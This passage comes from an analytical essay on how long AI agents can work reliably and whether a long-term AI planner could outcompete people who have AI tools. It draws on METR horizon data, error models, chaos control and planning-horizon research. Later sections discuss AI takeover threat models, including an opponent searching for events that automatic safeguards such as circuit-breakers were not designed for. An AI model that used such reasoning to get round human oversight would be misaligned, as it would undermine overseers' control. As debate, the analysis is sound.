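| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

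The last range is so wide because Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could show where it starts to fail. In May 2026 METR added an early result for Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd of the organisation 80,000 Hours estimated a horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the best models available by November, extrapolating from a general index of AI capability.

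METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The human times are another source of error. In January METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results under different assumptions about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend is therefore more certain than any one model's horizon.

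Multiplying task length by the same factor can also add different amounts of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

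METR's repeated runs also show that retrying would help an agent less than it would if runs failed independently. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an independent 50 per cent chance of success, five tries and a reliable check would solve 97 per cent of such tasks. With GPT-5's actual results, more tries would solve little more than two-thirds, because it failed every run on the remaining third. Such consistency is common. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that an agent's runs on a task all had the same result in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent if runs failed independently.

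### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the simple error model explains METR's results. In his version, each step is a minute of human work, and an agent has the same chance of failing in each one. Its success rate therefore halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount, so its 50 per cent horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two days' work. Under this model, the chance of failure per minute fell from about 18 per cent for GPT-4 to 0.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

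The model predicts that an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes and a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord's curve also fitted the data about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. The ratio is weak evidence, though, because METR's 80 and 50 per cent horizons come from the same simple curve and so are not fully independent (METR, 2026).

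A constant failure rate didn't fit people's results as well. People succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, so with a constant failure rate they would succeed at about 0.4 per cent of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph might combine people of different ability.

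In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall as a task goes on, and the rate fell for every model. On a task twice as long as an agent's 50 per cent horizon, a constant rate predicts success 25 per cent of the time, while Hamilton's curve predicts about 35 per cent for a typical AI agent and 41 per cent for people.

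The choice of curve matters most when a user needs high reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but on Hamilton's, the tasks an agent can complete 99 per cent of the time are one-twentieth as long. Ord concluded that nobody knows how long a task today's agents can complete 99 per cent of the time.

Zhao showed that the new reading is also flawed, because a success rate that declines slowly doesn't show that agents fail less often as they get further into a task. The tasks themselves differ. Imagine that half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. An agent then succeeds at 72 per cent of one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of ten-hour tasks. It loses 28 per cent of its successes in the first hour, but only about 7 per cent of those remaining between ten hours and eleven. The failure rate never changes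 within any task, but it seems to fall because nearly all the successes at ten hours come from easy tasks.

Repeated runs can help separate these explanations. Two runs of a two-hour task contain as much work as one run of a four-hour task. If the failure rate is constant within each task, and long tasks are no harder per hour than short ones, an agent should succeed in both shorter runs as often as in the single longer one. For the five strongest models in METR's first dataset, Zhao found that agents succeeded in both shorter runs more often than in the longer one, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task.

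This evidence isn't conclusive. In METR's newer dataset, the result was no longer clear for any leading model once Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people doing. Longer tasks may also be harder per hour, for instance because they require more specialised knowledge. Zhao recommends testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

### Errors that follow from earlier errors

Sinha and colleagues had already tried something similar with a very simple task. They gave language models the plan and all the necessary knowledge, so a model could fail only in carrying out the plan. Each model had a list of words with a number for each, and at every turn it had to look up certain words and add their numbers to a running total. Models that could do a single turn reliably still made more mistakes as the number of turns grew.

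This happened partly because a language model reads its earlier answers before it writes the next one. The models made more errors when those answers already contained errors, and larger models were no less prone to this.

Lowering the starting error rate helps much less if the rate rises during the task. At a constant error rate of 1 per cent, half of all attempts get through 69 steps without an error, and cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent raises this to 693 steps. If the rate instead rises by 0.01 percentage points with every step, these figures fall to 54 and about 108. An agent can therefore gain more from stopping errors from spreading, for example by deleting faulty work from its record, than from higher accuracy at the start.

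Reasoning at length before answering, a form of test-time compute, reduced the problem and let models carry out many more steps in a single turn. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it reasoned this way. Computing speed helps because reasoning steps run one after another, and a faster machine can complete more of them before a deadline. Many leading models now reason before they answer, so their own earlier errors should affect them less. But adding numbers is far simpler than a month of software work, where a mistaken assumption on the first day can affect everything built on it.

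### Simulated shops and real research

Running a shop is a harder test, because the effects of a decision last. An agent that buys too much stock in March may run out of cash in May. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each job was simple, but the models' performance often deteriorated over time. The best models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong. A model might misread a delivery date or forget an order, then become absorbed in an irrelevant problem, and models rarely recovered from this. These failures didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a lack of memory probably didn't cause them.

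In 2025, Anthropic had a Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. The model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to many customers who asked for them, and the shop lost money. Its poor judgement affected many decisions in the same way, so retrying each one would have helped little.

Later simulations are larger. *AutoVend* (2026) lists tests that cover a supermarket, groups of online stores, a full simulated year with one vending machine, and several competing agents that each run a machine. Most score an agent mainly by the money it makes. A good score shows the agent avoided disaster for a year, but it is weaker evidence of planning, since an agent might get one just by reordering whatever is running low.

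The most detailed recent evidence about real work comes from AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update, estimates how often agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

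These figures allow a rough test of the half-life model. If the failure rate were constant, doubling a task's length would square the success rate, so agents should have succeeded at about 21 per cent of the longer tasks in October and about 5 per cent in March. They succeeded at 35 per cent and 13 per cent. Success therefore falls more slowly with length than a constant failure rate would predict, as it does in METR's data. Differences between tasks could also explain this, since agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run but only 25 per cent of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users.

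Naam argues that such figures show how far METR's results exaggerate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear or impossible requests. Extrapolating METR's trend gives a task length 33 times the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, whereas an employee who knows the project may finish the same work several times faster. The rest probably comes from vaguer instructions and weaker checks at work.

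Weak checks are a visible problem at OpenAI. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (2026), found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

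### When the result takes years to appear

The growth in task time horizons shows that agents make fewer fatal mistakes and recover from more of their other mistakes, but not that they plan further ahead. An agent debugging a program, for example, can run it after each change and use the result to choose its next step. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR's own researchers list other ways their original tasks differ from ordinary work: a program can score every task, no other agents cooperate or compete, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks punish a single mistake severely. Setting a firm's strategy usually differs from these tasks in all four ways.

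METR's newer tasks test judgement more directly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding success, which is easy when a program can check the answer and hard when success is vague or slow to appear, as in choosing a direction for research. OpenAI's September report found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents produced. That may reflect what the researchers chose to delegate as much as what the agents could do.

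Researchers could directly measure how far ahead an AI agent plans by having it run a simulated shop. They could offer it a cheap supplier whose poor goods drive customers away after 30, 90 or 180 days, and give it enough information at the start to foresee this. The longest delay at which the agent still avoids that supplier would show how far ahead it compares consequences. Because a simulated year passes quickly, researchers could repeat the test many times and vary the computing speed, the model and the information separately.

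Retrying no longer helps with a real ten-year strategy, because the firm can't repeat a year that went badly. The board can correct course when the firm misses an earlier target, but meeting a target is only weak evidence that the strategy is on track. For example, a price cut may win the planned market share in year two but leave too little money for the new factory in year five.

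## When fast reaction or a small lead is enough

A firm that can't foresee its market in year five may still do well if it notices changes early and adjusts. It may also win by seeing only slightly further ahead than its rivals. If either is true of long-term strategy in general, a short prediction horizon matters less than Guinn, Barak and Edelman suppose.

### Steering a chaotic system

People often credit the mathematician John von Neumann with the maxim "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." According to Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes*, the wording comes from the physicist Freeman Dyson's recollection of a talk von Neumann gave at Princeton in about 1950 on what large computers might do for meteorology, and is not an exact quotation. The idea is that the sensitivity that makes forecasts of an unstable process fail also lets a small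 push have a large effect.

Nobody can foresee the effect of a single push for long, so it only exchanges one unpredictable future for another. A series of pushes can avoid this problem if each one follows a new measurement and has to work only for a short time. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed how to choose the pushes.

A chaotic system keeps passing close to repeating cycles but never settles into one, because any small departure from the cycle grows. The simplest cycle is a single point. Guinn's map has one at about −0.966 metres, since squaring −0.966 and subtracting 1.9 gives the same number again. Close to this point, each step multiplies the object's distance from it by about 1.93 and moves the object to the other side. An object that starts 1 centimetre away is 1.9 centimetres away after one step, 3.8 after two and 56 after six.

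Suppose that at every step a controller can measure the object's position to within a millimetre and give it a small push. It multiplies the measured distance from the point by 1.93 to predict the next movement, then pushes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The object lands within about 2 millimetres of the point each time, and no push has to exceed 6 millimetres. The controller can hold the object in place for a million steps while predicting only one step ahead, whereas a forecast based on the same measurements would fail within about 20 steps if there were no pushes. Anyone who knows about the controller can also predict where the object will be at step 1,000.

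The controller first has to wait until the system comes close enough for a small push to work. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for how the average wait depends on the largest push allowed. In their example, a chaotic map with two variables, reducing that limit tenfold lengthens the average wait about fifteenfold by this formula. Random disturbances can also knock the system too far away for a small push to work, and it then moves chaotically until it happens to return.

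The method doesn't require the system's equations, since the controller can estimate what it needs from past measurements. Experimenters used it on a physical system later in 1990. But small pushes can only hold a system in a pattern that it already almost follows. A company's board could perhaps use them to keep a product's sales steady, but not to move the company into a different business.

### Planning again after every step

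Engineers use a more general version of this approach called *model predictive control*. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the result and plans again. Errors in the later steps do little harm, because the controller replaces those steps before reaching them.

*Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor* (Miyoshi and Sun, 2022) tested a similar cycle on Lorenz's 1963 three-variable model. The model's state circles one of two centres and switches between them at irregular times, and the aim was to keep it on one side. The controller had only noisy measurements, which it used to run three slightly different forecasts. If any forecast predicted a switch, the controller compared it with one that didn't and used the difference to choose a series of tiny pushes. It then measured and forecast again. Tiny random pushes were ineffective.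 The controlled system stayed on the chosen side at least 80 per cent of the time, according to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022).

Longer forecasts let Miyoshi and Sun use smaller pushes, less than 3 per cent of the size of the measurement errors, because a push made earlier has more time to grow. If its effect doubles every hour, for example, a push made ten hours sooner can be about a thousand times smaller. A planner with little foresight can therefore often compensate with more force. A better method can also reduce the foresight needed. Kawasaki and Kotsuki (2024), in *Leading the Lorenz 63 system toward the prescribed regime*, applied model predictive control to the same system, with a limit on the size of each push, and needed much shorter forecasts than earlier studies.

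Nobody has yet done this with the real weather, so von Neumann's maxim has held up better for prediction than for control. In a larger simplified model, *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) reduced extreme events with small, local and occasional pushes. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) tried changing the water vapour near the ground in a simulated cyclone. Miyoshi and Sun warn that engineers may be unable to push the atmosphere hard enough, and according to ThatsMaths, people are far from being able to deflect a hurricane.

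### How fast is fast enough

How far ahead a controller must predict depends on how quickly it can correct its errors. Suppose an error doubles every second and the controller measures to within a millimetre. If it corrects every three seconds, the error can grow to 8 millimetres between corrections. A machine that has to stay within a centimetre of its path must correct at least every 3.3 seconds, but it never has to predict further ahead than that. Reacting a thousand times faster would help little, because the millimetre of measurement error would remain.

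Sandberg calls the change at such a threshold a "cybernetic feedback shift", in which an unstable system becomes stable once its controller reacts fast enough. One of his examples is steering a boat. Suppose the boat points 10 degrees too far to the right, and every minute the helmsman reads the error and turns the boat by that amount. If the readings are current, one turn puts the boat on course. If they are a minute old, the helmsman corrects an error that no longer exists, and the boat swings between 10 degrees right and 10 degrees left forever. If they are two minutes old, the swings grow, first to 20 degrees left and then to 40 degrees right.

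Fresher readings would solve the problem, but the helmsman could also solve it by making smaller turns or allowing for those made since the last reading. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, did something similar for chaotic systems that move too fast for the method of Ott and colleagues, calculating each push one or more cycles before the system needed it. In Guinn's map, a controller that predicts the present from a measurement one step old can keep the object within about 4 millimetres of the point, instead of 2. The error grows to about 5 centimetres with a measurement five steps old, and to more than a metre with one ten steps old, when control fails. Prediction can replace speed, but only if the delay is well within the prediction horizon.

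Sandberg's other examples show how suddenly a system can become fast enough. An airbag's control unit has 15 to 30 milliseconds from the start of a crash to decide whether to fire. Electronics could do this by the early 1970s, and faster chips have mostly made the decision more sophisticated. Japan's earthquake warning system could stop trains before the shaking reached them once detection and transmission were quick enough.

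### What faster thinking can't hurry

Sandberg also describes limits that remain however fast the computer is. A sensor that takes readings more often collects less signal for each one, so random noise makes up more of it. The firm in the running example might sell 100 units a day, with chance variation of about 10, and cut its price hoping to sell 5 per cent more. One day's figures can't show whether the cut worked. The firm has reasonable evidence only after 16 days. If sales did rise by 5 per cent, it should have sold 80 extra units by then, twice the typical chance variation of 40 over that period. A machine that analyses each day's figures in a microsecond still has to wait about as long.

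Machinery also responds slowly, and larger machinery usually takes longer. Sandberg concludes that fast computation helps small systems with strong signals more than large systems with weak, uncertain signals. A drone's motors respond to a command almost at once, whereas a new factory might take two years to build, so its owner needs to foresee demand at least that far ahead.

Acting before the evidence arrives is possible but risky. In 2013 the Israeli military posted a tweet about the 1973 Yom Kippur War, and oil prices jumped. Sandberg explains that traders who must react first have no time to check a signal. Once prices are moving, acting only on what is true may even be irrational for a trader.

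The planner must also be able to reverse a choice in order to correct it. The board can reverse a price cut next week, but it can't take back a trade secret it has published. Before making an irreversible choice, the board needs to look as far ahead as the consequences will last, because reacting quickly afterwards can only limit the damage. Sometimes it can divide such a choice into smaller ones, for example by leasing a small factory before it builds a large one.

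Unlike the pinball and the weather, a business rival tries to defeat the firm. If the firm reviews its prices every hour instead of every week, its rival can do the same. Sandberg observes that nothing changes if a controller and the thing it tracks speed up together. A rival might also learn how the firm reacts and exploit this, for example by cutting prices briefly to provoke a matching cut that the firm can't afford. Fast reaction therefore substitutes well for foresight when feedback is quick, actions are reversible and nobody is working against the planner, but many of a board's largest decisions meet none of these conditions.

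### When looking further makes a plan worse

If a planner's model is inaccurate, planning further ahead can lead to worse decisions, even with unlimited computing power. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (2015), Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues studied agents that learn a model from limited experience and then follow the plan that looks best in it. They used a *discount factor* to set how far ahead an agent looked. This is the weight given to a reward one step later, relative to an immediate one. A factor of 0.5 corresponds to looking about two steps ahead, and 0.99 to about 100.

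Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with ten situations and two possible actions. Agents learned from between 5 and 50 trial runs of ten steps each, and the researchers scored the agents' plans with a discount factor of 0.99, which corresponds to looking 100 steps ahead. On average, the agents did best when they planned with a discount factor below 0.65, which corresponds to looking less than three steps ahead. The best planning horizon became longer with more data.

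The explanation is a form of overfitting, which means treating accidents in the data as real patterns. Each problem has ten situations with two possible actions in each, so there are 1,024 possible plans. An agent that knows the rewards and considers only the next one will always pick the same plan, however wrong it is about what happens later. As it looks further ahead, more plans could come out best depending on its model, so there are more ways for errors in the model to make a bad plan look good. Similarly, a board might find a strategy whose enormous projected profits in year eight come entirely from an accident in three years of sales data.

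In another test, the agents had an exact simulator but could run it only a limited number of times. An intermediate planning depth again gave the best results, and this depth grew as the number of simulated runs rose from 5,000 to 20,000 to 100,000. So more compute lengthens the useful planning horizon when the simulator is accurate. When the model comes from scarce experience, a faster machine only finds the misleading plan sooner, and the agent needs more data instead.

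The best planning horizon can also differ between parts of one problem. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how large its model's errors are around each situation and plans further ahead where they are smaller. The agent learned good behaviour more efficiently than the agents it was compared with. By the same reasoning, a university could use birth records to plan its buildings decades ahead, but plan its course on the latest software only a year or two ahead.

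These experiments used small random problems, where the effects of one action soon fade, so they don't show that three steps are enough in general. A planner that looks only three days ahead would always choose the cheap supplier whose poor goods drive customers away after 90 days. Jiang, Singh and Tewari found in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* that, when the model is accurate, how much harm short planning can do depends on features of the rewards and of how one situation leads to another.

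### How a small lead can decide a contest

Even if extra intelligence extends foresight only slightly, that extra foresight might be worth a great deal. *Complexity no Bar to AI* uses this point against the fourth and fifth premises of the argument from computational complexity. The fourth is that an agent gains only slightly more reward from solving slightly larger problems, and the fifth is that slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

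Gwern points out that competition can turn a tiny difference in performance into a large difference in reward. An athlete can win a race by a fraction of a second. A shipping company's profit may be only a few per cent of its revenue. If it has revenue of £100 million and costs of £97 million, planning routes that cut its costs by 1 per cent raises its profit by about a third.

Gwern disputes the fifth premise, arguing that small advantages accumulate. His example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak Elo rating of 2882, and the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated 3358. The Elo formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win a five-game match about 99.8 per cent of the time.

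The calculation ignores draws, but this doesn't weaken Gwern's conclusion. An expected score of 94 per cent could mean 88 wins and 12 draws in every hundred games. Komodo would then fail to win the match only if all five games were drawn, which would happen about once in 40,000 matches.

A more serious weakness is that 476 Elo points is a large lead. Strong programs gain 30 to 60 points each time their thinking time doubles, so a program would need 8 to 16 doublings to gain that much. A player with a small lead, such as a 52 per cent chance of winning each game with no draws, wins a five-game match only about 54 per cent of the time and a 1,000-game match about 89 per cent of the time. Small leads do add up, but they may need far more rounds than a company or a country gets.

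In *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, Guinn largely concedes that a fast reaction or a small lead can be enough. He accepts that a machine able to predict share prices five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading, and that an accountant who finds 3 per cent more tax savings will get the work. He also estimates that a player who makes a better move 5 per cent of the time wins 60 to 70 per cent of games. This is a better example of small advantages adding up than the match with Carlsen, because the initial difference is small. A player who wins 65 per cent of games wins about 76 per cent of five-game matches.

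A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay on LessWrong similarly argued that an actor often needs to be only one step ahead of an adversary to win everything at stake. The reader wrote that an army able to predict the weather one day further ahead than its enemy might have a major advantage. This is plausible if the army can move within a day, but the extra day of warning changes little if its ships need a week to prepare.

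These examples show that small gains in foresight can have large consequences. Guinn still doubts that autonomous machines will easily outdo people, partly because he expects them to be only modestly better at planning. That reason is weak because he grants that a modest lead can dominate a market. His other reason is stronger. He argues that people can build their own machines as tools to compete with the autonomous ones.

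### People with AI tools of their own

Barak and Edelman compare a long-term AI planner with people who have AI tools, and their comparison also applies to small leads. A trading program that predicts five seconds further ahead than a person has no lead over a person who uses an equally good program. An AI skilled at breaking into computers would face software that people had proved secure with the help of their own AI. To take control, the long-term planner would need an advantage that such tools can't give people.

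Barak and Edelman also argue that people can use a strategy without being able to invent it. In theoretical computer science, checking an answer is generally easier than finding it, so a tool might use a lot of computation to find a plan and then explain it to a simple checker. This works well for a bridge or a proof but less well for a ten-year strategy, so people may have to choose between trusting a plan they can't check and using a simpler one that they can. How much they lose by choosing the simpler plan depends on whether the complicated plans are really better, which Barak and Edelman doubt.

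Chess suggests that AI tools may keep people competitive only for a while. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of people and programs regularly beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human players would be superfluous. Gwern likewise reports that by 2018 human partners added nothing to the programs. People may remain useful for longer in running a company, because an AI can't practise that millions of times as it can chess.

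Speed is a further problem for the human team. Sandberg observes that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, so having a person approve every action removes much of the benefit of fast tools. People can deal with this by setting rules in advance. For example, stock exchanges have automatic circuit-breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply, much faster than any official could. However, these rules respond only to events that their designers described, and an opponent that plans ahead can look for one the designers missed.

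One reader objected that Barak and Edelman have to show that *every* elaborate strategy fails, while an AI needs to find only one that works. This is partly right, since a single undefended weakness can be enough to win. But a working strategy is little help if the AI can't tell it beforehand from a hundred others that look equally good and would fail.

### Whether a lead grows or disappears

A small lead is most valuable in a contest where the winner takes everything. The trading firm whose order arrives first gets the whole bargain, even if a rival's order arrives only a millisecond later. Sandberg cites an estimate that a one-millisecond lead was worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more. By contrast, a bakery that is 1 per cent better than its neighbour will probably get only a few more customers.

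When competitors can each win part of the prize, a small lead takes time to grow. Suppose better planning lets one firm grow by 6 per cent a year while its rival grows by 5. If they start at the same size, the faster-growing firm is about 10 per cent larger after ten years and 61 per cent larger after fifty. If the rival copies every improvement a year later, the gap stays at about 1 per cent. The long-run gap therefore depends a lot on whether the leader can keep its methods secret, or can use its early gains to obtain something the rival can't copy, such as the only suitable site for a port.

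Luck can hide a lead for a long time. If chance typically shifts the difference between the two firms' growth rates by 15 percentage points a year, the better planner has only about a 58 per cent chance of being ahead after ten years, and 68 per cent after fifty. Unlike a single company with one ten-year strategy, an AI that runs thousands of separate businesses could average out much of this luck within a year, as a casino does, unless the same recession hits all of them.

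A lead in speed is especially easy to lose, because rivals can often buy the same hardware. Once every trading firm reacts in a millisecond, none of them profits from that speed, but a firm that went back to slower machines would lose to the rest.
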